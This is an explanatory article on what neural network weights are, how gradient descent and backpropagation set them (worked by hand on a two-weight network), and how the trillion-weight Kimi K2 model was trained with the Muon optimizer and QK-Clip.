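# Neural network weights: what they are, how training sets them, and why they are guarded

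## What a weight is and how a model uses its weights

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives into one number and passes the result to further units. The network's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next. In training, a computer starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples.

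Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. The largest have a trillion weights or more, and almost everything a model has learned is stored in its weights. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, alter it and copy it again without the developer's involvement, so some developers publish their weights and others guard them against theft.

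### One neuron, then a layer

The standard unit, an artificial neuron, computes

y = f(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b)

Here x1 and x2 are the inputs, and w1 and w2 are the weights that multiply them. The bias, b, is a learned number that the neuron adds to the weighted sum, and f is a fixed function called the activation function. The network's parameters are its weights, its biases and a few other learned numbers.

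A neuron with inputs of 1 and 0.5, weights of 0.8 and −0.4, and a bias of 0.1 computes the sum (0.8 × 1) + (−0.4 × 0.5) + 0.1 = 0.7. It then applies the function f to this sum to get the output y. A common choice for f is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so here y = 0.7. The older sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, would give about 0.67.

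A weight's sign determines whether increasing an input raises or lowers the sum, and its size determines by how much. Raising x1 by 0.1 adds 0.08 to the sum, while raising x2 by 0.1 subtracts 0.04. If w2 were −2, the same inputs would give a sum of −0.1, which ReLU would turn into 0. If w2 were zero, x2 would have no effect on y. A weight's size alone is a poor guide to its importance, though, because a large weight does very little if its input always stays near zero. The bias moves the point at which the neuron becomes active. Aalto University's *Basics of neural networks* describes it as a shift of the threshold, which lets a neuron respond to weak inputs or only to strong ones.

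A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same inputs. Suppose two more neurons join the first:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on x1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Weight on x2 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bias | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sum for inputs 1 and 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Output after ReLU | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 |

The top two rows are the layer's weight matrix, with one row for each input and one column for each neuron. Computing all the sums at once is a matrix multiplication, an operation that graphics chips do very fast. The three outputs become the inputs to the next layer, which has its own weight matrix.

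Stacking layers gains nothing unless f is nonlinear, meaning that its graph is not a straight line. If one neuron computes h = 2x + 1 and the next computes y = 3h − 4, with no f in between, then y = 6x − 1, which a single neuron could have computed. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, shows that two whole layers with matrices W1 and W2 and biases b1 and b2 are likewise equivalent to one layer with the matrix W1W2 and the bias b1W2 + b2. Another textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), reports a numerical check in which the two-layer and one-layer versions agreed to within 1.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. With ReLU between the two neurons, the first one outputs 0 for x below −0.5, so y stays at −4; above that point y climbs as before. The graph now has a bend, which no linear network can produce, and with enough neurons a network can put bends wherever they are needed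 to fit the data.

### The weight matrices of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture (an arrangement of units and operations) that dates from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) goes through the transformer's matrices in the order of the computation, and this section follows the same order.

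First a small program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary. The embedding matrix has one row of numbers, or vector, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the row for each token in the text. These numbers are weights like any others, because looking up a row is the same as multiplying the matrix by a vector that has a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Each token's row becomes the starting value of its residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put this vector's length at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

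Each layer of a transformer has two parts, and OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96 layers. The first part, attention, carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with four matrices. The query and key matrices produce a score for every earlier token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to one. The value matrix extracts information from each token's stream, and the head mixes these extracts in proportion to the fractions. The output matrix then converts the mixture into a vector, which the head adds to the current token's stream. In "The capital of France is", a head at "is" might take most of its mixture from "France". Papers often call the fractions "attention weights", but they are not weights in the sense used here, because the model computes them afresh for every text.

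The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. Its neurons work like those in the worked example, but on a larger scale. An input matrix computes their sums from the residual stream, f acts on each sum, and an output matrix turns the results into another vector to add to the stream. Many language models, including Meta's Llama, leave out the biases. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation of these two matrices, in which the weights leading into a neuron detect a pattern and the weights leading out of it hold what the neuron adds to the stream when that pattern appears.

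After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final residual stream into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.88 and 0.12. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one. Some models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, as *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) notes, while others learn a separate matrix for each.

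*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes a real model small enough to list. The model adds numbers modulo 113, so its vocabulary is 113 numbers plus an equals sign, which the table leaves out. Its residual stream is 128 numbers long.

| Matrix | What it does | Weights in the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Gives each token its starting vector | 113 × 128 = 14,464 |
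| Query and key | Score earlier tokens for relevance | 128 × 32 = 4,096 each, per head |
| Value and output | Carry information between tokens | 128 × 32 = 4,096 each, per head |
| MLP input | Computes the sums of 512 neurons | 128 × 512 = 65,536 |
| MLP output | Adds the neurons' results to the stream | 512 × 128 = 65,536 |
| Unembedding | Turns the final stream into logits | 128 × 113 = 14,464 |

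Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, in which the token's embedding goes straight to the unembedding. Such a model predicts the next token from the current token alone, so its weights can at most record which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Larger models also contain this direct path, with the contributions of all the layers added to it.

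Because the layers only add to the stream, the final logits are a sum, and a researcher can work out how much each head or MLP contributed to the choice of a token. A researcher can also see which tokens score highest at intermediate layers. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing facts in transformers, does this by applying the unembedding matrix to the stream at those layers.

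A single weight is harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, and every matrix connected to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Every entry of the embedding matrix would then have a new value, so an isolated entry of, say, 0.03 has no fixed meaning. Inside an MLP, f acts on each neuron separately, which removes the freedom to rotate, and Ferrando and colleagues conclude that individual neurons there are more likely to mean something on their own.

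### What belongs to the weights and what does not

An activation is a value that the network computes for one particular input. In the worked example, 0.8, −0.4 and 0.1 are parameters, whereas the output of 0.7 is an activation. If the inputs change to 0 and 1, the sum becomes −0.3 and the output becomes 0, but the weights stay the same. Similarly, a conversation with a chatbot produces enormous numbers of activations, which the computer eventually discards, but the weights change only if somebody trains or edits the model.

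A model's weights are separate from its architecture and its code. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) compares deep learning to fitting a curve through data points. Choosing a straight line, y = ax + c, or a cubic is like choosing an architecture, and finding the values of a and c is like training. Two models with identical architectures may behave quite differently because their weights differ. The code is the program that carries out the multiplications. It is largely interchangeable because different programs can run the same weights and get nearly identical results.

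To run a language model, a person needs the file of weights, a description of the architecture that states where each matrix goes, and the tokenizer. The rows of the embedding matrix follow the tokenizer's order, so with the wrong tokenizer, the word "cat" could fetch the row trained for "seventeen", and the output would be nonsense. Running the model doesn't require the training data or the computing power used in training, but the computer does need enough memory for the weights.

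The size of a weight file, and so the memory it needs, is the number of weights times the bytes used to store each one. One trillion weights at 2 bytes each take up 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). At 4 bytes each, the standard format for neural networks before 2-byte formats replaced it, the same model would need 4 TB. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which reduces the size to 1 TB at one byte per weight and a little over half a terabyte at four bits. A model with 7 billion weights at 2 bytes each needs only 14 gigabytes, which many laptops can hold.

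Shorter formats are less accurate. A common 2-byte format, bfloat16, has one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and seven for the digits, and the closest value it can store to 0.8 is 0.80078125. Rounding all three parameters of the example neuron this way changes its sum from 0.7 to about 0.7007. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so the file also stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights.

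Even 2 TB of weights fits on one portable drive, but running a model of that size takes a group of graphics chips, because the weights have to sit in fast memory and no single chip has enough of it.

An open-weight model, such as Llama 2, is one whose weights anyone may download, usually under a licence. The developer of a closed-weight model, such as GPT-3, keeps the weights, and users send text to the developer's computers and receive text back. An open-weight release usually includes less than an open-source release of ordinary software, because the developer can publish the weights but withhold the training data and training code. A developer can refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model when people use it through the developer's computers, but not when they run a downloaded copy on their own.

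### Where the idea of connection strength came from

The idea of a weight came from theories of the brain. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, described nets of all-or-none neurons, each of which fires when a fixed number of its synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) are active at once. One cell could have more influence than another only by having more synapses, and a single active inhibitory synapse blocked firing completely. The net never changed, so it could not learn. Hebb (1949), in *The Organization of Behavior*, proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical process makes it more effective at doing so. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, asked in what form the brain stores information, and his model stored it in connections whose strengths changed with experience.

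A weight is only loosely comparable to a synapse. The Stanford course notes *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* call the artificial neuron a very coarse model, since a real synapse is a complex system that changes over time and the branches of a nerve cell do their own computations. The brain also has separate excitatory and inhibitory inputs, which make up roughly 85% and 15% of the total according to LibreTexts' *Basic Biology of a Neuron as Detector*, whereas training can change a single weight from positive to negative, such as from 0.1 to −0.1.

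### Two senses of "sensitive"

People call weights sensitive in two largely unrelated senses. The numerical sense is how much the model's behaviour changes when a weight changes slightly. In the example neuron with ReLU, raising w1 by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01, while raising w2 by the same amount raises it by only 0.005, because x2 is half as large as x1. If x2 were zero, changing w2 would not affect the output. Numerical sensitivity therefore depends on the input as well as the weight. Training uses these sensitivities, or slopes, to find better values for the weights.

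In the security sense, weights are sensitive if disclosing or tampering with them can do harm. A closed model's weights can be highly sensitive in this sense even if rounding every number would hardly affect its answers. A student's practice network is not worth stealing but may contain a weight whose slightest change ruins the output. Publishing weights removes the risk of disclosure, but someone could still alter a copy and pass it off as the original.

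## Gradient descent worked by hand on a network with two weights

Gradient descent, the standard method of training, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Large language models learn this way too, but a network with two weights is enough to show each step.

The network has one input, one hidden neuron (a neuron between the input and the output) and one output. It has no biases:

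h = ReLU(w1·x)

y = w2·h

In the single training example, the output y should be 2 when x is 2. The starting weights are w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 0.8.

### The loss and its slopes

With these weights, the hidden neuron's sum is 0.5 × 2 = 1. ReLU leaves it unchanged, so h = 1 and y = 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, which is 1.2 too low. A loss function converts the error into a single number that training tries to lower. The one used here is

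loss = ½(y − target)² = ½ × (−1.2)² = 0.72

Squaring makes the loss positive whether the output is too high or too low. The ½ is a convenience that makes the slope of the loss with respect to y equal to y − target.

Language models output probabilities, so they use a different loss, usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the earlier two-token example, with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, the loss is 0.13 if the first token came next and 2.13 if the second did. The gradient is then computed and the weights updated in the same way as for two weights.

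The slope for a weight is the change in the loss per unit of change in that weight, for very small changes. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each weight. Gradient descent uses the chain rule from calculus to find them. By this rule, if b changes three times as fast as a, and c changes twice as fast as b, then c changes six times as fast as a. The effect of w1 on the loss passes through the hidden neuron's sum, then h, then y, so its slope is the product of the slopes along that path. The calculation is easiest when it starts at the loss and works backwards.

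| Slope of the loss with respect to | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the output y | y − target = 0.8 − 2 | −1.2 |
| the weight w2 | −1.2 × h = −1.2 × 1 | −1.2 |
| the hidden value h | −1.2 × w2 = −1.2 × 0.8 | −0.96 |
| the hidden neuron's sum | −0.96 × 1, the slope of ReLU for positive sums | −0.96 |
| the weight w1 | −0.96 × x = −0.96 × 2 | −1.92 |

The gradient is therefore −1.92 for w1 and −1.2 for w2. Both values are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss, as expected when the output is too low.

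One can check a slope by nudging the weight and running the network again. With w1 at 0.51, h becomes 1.02, y becomes 0.816 and the loss becomes 0.7009. The loss has fallen by about 0.0191, close to the fall of 0.01 × 1.92 = 0.0192 predicted from the slope. The two figures differ slightly because the loss follows a curve, while the prediction follows a straight line that touches the curve at one point.

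### Updating the weights

Gradient descent changes each weight by minus its slope times the learning rate, a small positive number that somebody chooses before training. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update is

w1 = 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.92 = 0.692

w2 = 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.92

The output rises to about 1.27 and the loss falls to about 0.264. The slopes are different at the new weights, so the next update starts by recalculating them. They are now −1.337 for w1 and −1.006 for w2.

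| Updates made | w1 | w2 | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.720 |
| 1 | 0.692 | 0.920 | 1.273 | 0.264 |
| 2 | 0.826 | 1.021 | 1.685 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.890 | 1.073 | 1.909 | 0.004 |

The steps shrink even though the learning rate stays the same, because the slopes approach zero as the error does. The weights settle at about 0.915 and 1.093.

With a learning rate of 1, the same first step moves each weight in the right direction but much too far. w1 becomes 2.42 and w2 becomes 2, so h becomes 4.84, the output becomes 9.68 and the loss jumps from 0.72 to about 29.5. Extrapolating from the slopes, this step would lower the loss by 5.1, which is impossible because the loss starts at 0.72 and cannot go below zero.

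The second step at this rate starts from large positive slopes and sends w1 to −28.3 and w2 to −35.2. The hidden neuron's sum is now negative, so ReLU turns it into 0, the output is 0, and the loss is 2. Both slopes are then exactly zero, w1's because ReLU is flat for negative sums and w2's because w2 multiplies an h of 0. Gradient descent can't move either weight again, although the loss is almost three times what it was at the start.

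A very low learning rate is safe but slow. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) describes a test of this by their student Yves Chauvin. He trained networks with eight hidden neurons to learn exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks needed about 450 presentations on average with a learning rate of 0.1 and about 68 with a rate of 0.75. Above 0.75, training became unstable.

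The same report recommends momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous change, typically 0.9, to each new one. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to the heavy-ball method that the mathematician Boris Polyak published in 1964. In the two-weight example, momentum would make the second update larger, and the output would slightly overshoot the target, reaching 2.25. The loss would still be lower, at about 0.032 instead of 0.049. The optimizers that train current language models, such as AdamW and Muon, also use gradients from earlier steps.

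### Why backpropagation matters

Nudging gives approximately the right slopes, so in principle a computer could train a network by nudging alone, but a large network would take far too long. A network with two weights needs three runs for each update, one with the original weights and one for each nudge. A network with a trillion weights needs a trillion and one runs for each update, which would take more than 31,000 years at one second per run.

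Nudging can also give an inaccurate slope. The loss is curved, so a large nudge introduces error, while a very small one can be lost to rounding. In bfloat16, the 2-byte format described earlier, 0.501 rounds to 0.5, so nudging a weight of 0.5 by 0.001 would not change it.

Backpropagation is the backward calculation in the first table, applied to a whole network. It takes little computation because the calculations for different weights share most of their steps. The computer worked out the slope of −1.2 at the output once and used it for both w1 and w2. In a larger network, it uses the slope at a hidden neuron for every weight leading into that neuron, and again in the calculation for the layer before.

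If a neuron sends its value to several others, backpropagation adds up the contribution each one makes to its slope. Suppose h also fed a second output through a weight of 0.3, and the slope of the loss at that output were 0.5. The slope at h would then be −0.96 + 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.81, and the slope for w1 would be −1.62. A single backward pass gives the slope for every weight, however many paths lead from it to the loss.

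Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) report in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that computing the whole gradient with the backward method typically takes two to three times as much computation as the function itself, and always less than six times as much. They also timed both methods on a formula from physics. The nudging method took about 7 times as long as one evaluation of the formula with 8 variables, and almost 29 times as long with 50. The backward method took about twice as long as one evaluation in both cases.

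The saving in time requires extra memory, because the slope for w2 depends on h and the computer has to keep h from the forward pass until the backward pass uses it. In a large network, the computer has to keep activations throughout the network in the same way, which is one reason training a model takes much more memory than running it.

Earlier learning rules could not train hidden neurons. Rosenblatt's perceptron rule changed the weights only when a neuron's all-or-none output was wrong. The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff introduced in 1960, changes each weight in proportion to the error times the input to that weight. Gradient descent changed w2 in the same way in the first update, by 0.1 × 1.2 × 1 = 0.12. But the training examples give no target for a hidden neuron, so the delta rule has no direct error from which to adjust w1. Gradient descent can't use the perceptron's threshold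 function either, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. The 1985 report solved this with what it called the generalized delta rule. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made the method famous, but others had found it earlier. Baydin and colleagues note that many people credit Seppo Linnainmaa's work of 1970 with the first published description of the backward calculation, that control theorists knew the method in the 1960s, and that Paul Werbos described it more formally in 1974. David Parker rediscovered it independently in 1985, and Yann Le Cun studied a similar scheme that year.

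### Starting values, batches and local minima

The starting weights can't all be zero. With w1 = w2 = 0 in the example, both slopes are zero and the weights never change. If two hidden neurons in a larger network start with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they receive the same slopes at every step, so they stay identical and act as a single neuron. Small random starting weights prevent this. In one of their networks, Rumelhart and colleagues drew the starting weights uniformly at random between −0.3 and 0.3.

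The random starting values also affect where training ends. Starting from w1 = 0.8 and w2 = 0.5, the reverse of the values used above, the weights settle at about 1.093 and 0.915 instead of 0.915 and 1.093. If w1 started out negative, the weights would never change, because the network's only hidden neuron would output 0. A large network has many other neurons, and a neuron that is inactive for one input may well be active for another.

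With more than one training example, the loss is usually the average of the examples' losses, and the gradient is the average of their gradients. Suppose a second example has a target of 2 when x is 1. At the starting weights, the slopes of its loss are −1.28 for w1 and −0.8 for w2, and averaging them with the first example's slopes gives −1.6 and −1. No pair of weights can fit both examples, because w1·w2 would have to be 1 for the first and 2 for the second. The average loss is lowest when the product is 1.2. The network then outputs 2.4 for the first example and 1.2 for the second, while both targets are 2.

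Computing the average over all the training data before every update would be far too slow for a language model, so each update uses a batch, a small sample of the examples. A batch gives only an estimate of the full gradient, but the errors tend to average out over many small steps. Rumelhart and colleagues noted in 1985 that updating after every example departs from true gradient descent, but only negligibly if the learning rate is small enough.

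Gradient descent can also get stuck at a local minimum, a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss even though much better weights exist elsewhere. The region with negative w1 in the example is a flat version of this, because the loss stays at 2 after any small change to either weight. A network of linear neurons without hidden layers has no such local minima under a squared loss, because its loss is shaped like a bowl, but hidden neurons can create them.

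In practice, local minima were less of a problem than people had feared. The 1985 report describes training networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times and finding a local minimum only twice. Both times, the network answered two of the four input patterns correctly and gave 0.5 for the other two, and further training made the weights larger without improving the answers. In the 1986 paper, Rumelhart and colleagues reported finding poor local minima only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. They reasoned that extra connections add dimensions to the space of weights, and that these dimensions provide paths around the barriers. This evidence comes from small tasks and isn't a proof, but it suggests why a larger network may be easier to train.

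### Different weights, same function

The two-weight network has more than one perfect solution. For any positive w1 and any positive x, the output is w1·w2·x, so the loss is zero for every positive pair with w1·w2 = 1. Training found 0.915 and 1.093, but 0.5 and 2 would have done just as well:

| | w1 = 0.5, w2 = 2 | w1 = 2, w2 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden value for x = 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output for x = 2 | 2 | 2 |
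| Output for x = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Output for x = −1 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, not only for the training example, so they compute the same function. The weights have to be positive, because the pair −0.5 and −2 also has a product of 1, but its hidden neuron outputs 0 when x is 2.

*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the general rule.

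That paper shows that multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged. This works because doubling a ReLU neuron's sum exactly doubles its output. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that it fails for the sigmoid function, which turns a sum of 1 into 0.73 and a sum of 2 into only 0.88. Reordering the neurons of a layer, together with their weights, also leaves the network's function unchanged, whatever the activation function. A layer of 512 ReLU neurons therefore has 512 scaling factors that one can choose freely, and the number of possible orders has 1,167 digits.

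A transformer's attention heads can also produce the same scores with different weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes a family of changes to a head's query and key matrices that cancel out. The simplest is to double every query weight and halve every key weight.

A weight's value therefore has meaning only together with the other weights. We can't tell from w1 = 2 alone whether the network responds strongly or weakly to x, because w2 might be 0.5 or 50. Combining two networks by averaging their weights can also make the result worse than either network. The average of the pairs (0.5, 2) and (2, 0.5) is (1.25, 1.25), which gives an output of 3.125 and a loss of 0.63, although both original networks had a loss of zero.

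How much the loss changes when one weight changes also depends on the other weight. Raising w1 by 0.1 increases the loss from 0 to 0.08 in the first network of the table but only to 0.005 in the second, a sixteenfold difference between two networks that compute the same function. With the balanced pair (1, 1), raising either weight by 0.1 increases the loss to 0.02. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied how different weights can produce the same function in two-layer networks without activation functions. They found that requiring a network to withstand random noise in its weights greatly narrows the range of internal values it can use, whereas requiring it to withstand noise in its inputs does not. They also give an example in which one weight has no effect on the network's outputs for the training data, so training leaves it free to take any value.

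A small network from the 1986 paper shows how weights work in combination. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it to detect whether a row of six ones and zeros is symmetrical about its middle. The weights leading into one of its two hidden neurons ended up as 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. For the symmetrical row 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, they add up to zero, and the neuron's negative bias keeps it off. If the last digit changes to 0, the sum becomes 14.2, and the neuron turns on and switches off the output. The sizes are roughly in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so every pattern in one half of the row gives a different sum, and only its mirror image in the other half can cancel it. The 7.2 on the third input helps detect symmetry only because the fourth input has a weight of −7.2 and the other two pairs have different sizes.

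## How Kimi K2, a language model with a trillion weights, was trained

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, trained the language model Kimi K2 with the same loop as the two-weight network, but at a far larger scale and with a different rule for adjusting the weights. According to the company's technical report, *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), the model has 1.04 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens of text. The weights were adjusted after each batch of 67 million tokens, or about 231,000 times in all.

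### The model and the schedule

K2 uses only some of its weights for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, and 60 of its 61 layers have many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one. In each of these layers, a small matrix called the router scores 384 experts for each token. The token passes through the eight experts with the highest scores and through one more that processes every token. The layer then adds the experts' outputs to the residual stream.

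Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 weights, about 44 million in all. With 384 experts in each of 60 layers, the experts hold 1.01 trillion weights, nearly the whole model. Processing any one token uses only 32.6 billion weights, about 3% of the total.

The Kimi Team chose this design after small-scale experiments in which adding experts lowered the loss without increasing the number of weights used per token. A model with 8 times as many experts as it used per token needed 1.69 times as much computation to reach the same loss as one with 48 times as many. However, adding experts makes the model's file much larger and the systems for training and running it more complicated.

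The learning rate changed during the run:

| Stage | Length | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 500 updates | Rises to 0.0002 |
| Constant | Until 10 trillion tokens | 0.0002 |
| Decay | The next 5.5 trillion tokens | Falls to 0.00002 |
| Final phases | 400 billion tokens, then 60 billion tokens of longer passages | Falls to 0.000007 |

A low learning rate at the start, when the weights are still random, prevents the kind of overshoot that ruined the two-weight network. Lowering the rate again at the end lets the errors of individual batches average out.

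The text came from web pages, code, mathematics and reference material. Moonshot had a language model rewrite some of it, because a model learns less each time it sees the same text. The team tested the rewriting on an early version of K2, using a set of short factual questions. After ten passes over the original texts, the model answered 23.8% correctly. It answered 27.4% correctly after ten passes over a single rewritten version, and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rewritten versions.

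### How one token changes the weights

In pretraining, the text supplies its own answers, since the correct output at every position is simply the next token. Suppose a passage continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, "Lyon" 0.5 and all other tokens together 0.3. The loss is

loss = −ln(0.2) = 1.61

Softmax computes the probability of "Paris" by raising e to the power of its logit and dividing by the same quantity summed over the whole vocabulary. If z is the logit of the correct token, the loss is therefore

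loss = −z + ln(sum of e^logit over all tokens)

When the correct token's logit z rises slightly, the first term changes at a rate of −1 and the second at a rate equal to the token's probability. The slope for z is therefore that probability minus 1, here 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Every other logit appears only in the second term, so its slope is its own token's probability, such as 0.5 for "Lyon". As a check, raising the logit of "Paris" by 0.1 raises its probability to 0.216 and lowers the loss by 0.079, close to the predicted 0.08. If the model had already given "Paris" a probability of 0.99, the slope would be only −0.01, and the example would hardly change the weights.

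Backpropagation carries these slopes back through the model, starting with the unembedding weights. If one of the values in the final residual stream is 0.5, the weight that connects it to "Paris" has a slope of −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4, and the weight that connects it to "Lyon" has a slope of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Gradient descent would raise the weight for "Paris" and lower the one for "Lyon".

Every value in the final stream also gets a slope, combining contributions from all the logits. Because the layers only add to the stream, this slope reaches every layer's output directly, and later layers add further contributions to it. It then passes into the matrices of the router, the attention heads and the experts that processed the token. The heads took information from earlier tokens, so the slope also travels back to those tokens, and one prediction at "is" can adjust the embedding of "France".

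The 376 experts that the router didn't choose in a layer get no gradient from this token. But a batch has 67 million tokens, and each expert processes about 1.4 million of them on average, so in practice nearly every weight in the model gets a gradient at each update.

### AdamW

Plain gradient descent multiplies every slope by the same learning rate. In a transformer, some weights have slopes thousands of times larger than others, and a rate that suits one matrix may be far too high or too low for another. AdamW, for years the standard optimizer for language models, adjusts the step for each weight. Loshchilov and Hutter introduced it in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017). For a weight w whose current slope is g, it computes

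m = β1·m + (1 − β1)·g

v = β2·v + (1 − β2)·g²

w = w − η·(m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λ·w)

- m is a running average of the slope, a form of momentum. With β1 = 0.9, each new slope contributes a tenth.
- v is a running average of the squared slope, which measures how large the slopes have been regardless of their sign. A common value for β2 is 0.95.
- m̂ and v̂ are the same averages with a correction for having started at zero.
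- η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
- λ sets the weight decay, a pull on every weight towards zero.

On the first update, a weight with a slope of −0.4 has m̂ = −0.4 and √v̂ = 0.4, so their ratio is −1. A weight with a slope of −0.004 also has a ratio of −1. With a learning rate of 0.0002, both weights rise by 0.0002, although one slope is a hundred times the other. On later updates, the ratio depends on how consistent the slopes are. If they keep changing sign, m̂ stays near zero and the weight hardly moves.

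Weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every update, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. K2's optimizer uses λ = 0.1, so the factor is 0.99998 at the constant learning rate used for the first 10 trillion tokens. Over those tokens, a weight that received no gradient would shrink to about a twentieth of its starting value. Weights therefore stay large only if gradient updates keep offsetting the decay.

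### Muon works on whole matrices

K2's team used Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024. Muon makes use of the fact that a matrix acts as a unit to turn one vector into another, whereas AdamW treats a matrix as a list of separate numbers.

Suppose the averaged gradient of a small matrix is

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 2 |

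Multiplying this matrix by the vector (1, 1) gives (3, 3), three times the input. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), the same vector. So an update proportional to the gradient would change the layer's response to inputs like (1, 1) more strongly than its response to inputs like (1, −1).

On its first update, AdamW would divide each entry by its own size, giving a matrix of four ones. That matrix turns (1, −1) into zero, so the weaker change disappears. Muon keeps the directions and makes their strengths equal. This gives a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which changes the response to both inputs by the same amount.

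In general, a matrix stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, by factors called singular values. Muon pushes all of these towards 1 with a procedure called Newton–Schulz, which needs only matrix multiplications. In the simplest version, each round replaces each singular value s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. After an initial rescaling, the weaker direction in the example has a singular value of 0.32, and five rounds bring it to 0.997. Muon uses a tuned version that is faster but less exact.

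In the Kimi Team's notation, G is the gradient of a weight matrix W with n rows and m columns, and M is its momentum:

M = μ·M + G

O = Newton–Schulz(M) × 0.2 × √max(n, m)

W = W − η·(O + λ·W)

The factor after Newton–Schulz gives the entries of O a typical size of 0.2 whatever the shape of the matrix, about the same as in AdamW's updates. At K2's highest learning rate, a typical weight moves by about 0.00004 per update. Muon also needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running value per weight instead of two. At 4 bytes per value, that saves more than 4 TB for a model of K2's size.

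Moonshot's team reports that in its earlier experiments, Muon clearly outperformed AdamW with the same model size, training data and computing power. The team considers this important because good text is scarce, so an optimizer that improves the model more per token is worth some extra difficulty.

### Attention scores that grew out of bounds

An attention head scores an earlier token by multiplying the current token's query vector by the earlier token's key vector. In a test run that used Muon to train a model with 53 billion parameters, the largest scores soon passed 1,000. The team saw this problem more often with Muon than with AdamW. Scores that large usually make training unstable, with sudden jumps in the loss, and sometimes training never recovers.

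Much of the danger comes from softmax. If one token's score is even 20 points above the others, that token gets almost the whole mixture and the head's scores receive almost no gradient. Large scores also magnify small errors. An error of 0.1% in a score of 1,000 shifts it by 1, which changes that token's share relative to another's by a factor of 2.7. Each score is the product of a query and a key, so doubling the weights in both the query and key matrices quadruples it.

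Existing remedies didn't suit K2. Capping the scores before softmax doesn't stop the queries and keys from growing. Rescaling every query and key to a standard length requires the full keys, which K2's attention design never constructs when the model runs, in order to save memory.

The team instead shrank the weights, using a method it calls QK-Clip. After each update, the program looks up the largest score that each head produced in the batch. If that score is above 100, the program divides 100 by it and multiplies the head's query and key weights by the square root of the result. For a head with a maximum score of 400, the ratio is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5, so both sets of weights are halved and the same inputs would now give a score of 100. Because QK-Clip shrinks both sets, the head spreads its attention more evenly, whereas doubling the query weights and halving the key weights,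 as in the earlier example, leaves its behaviour unchanged.

All the heads in a layer share one part of K2's keys, which encodes the position of tokens. Shrinking it for one head would affect the others, so the program leaves it unchanged and multiplies the matching part of that head's queries by the full factor of 0.25.

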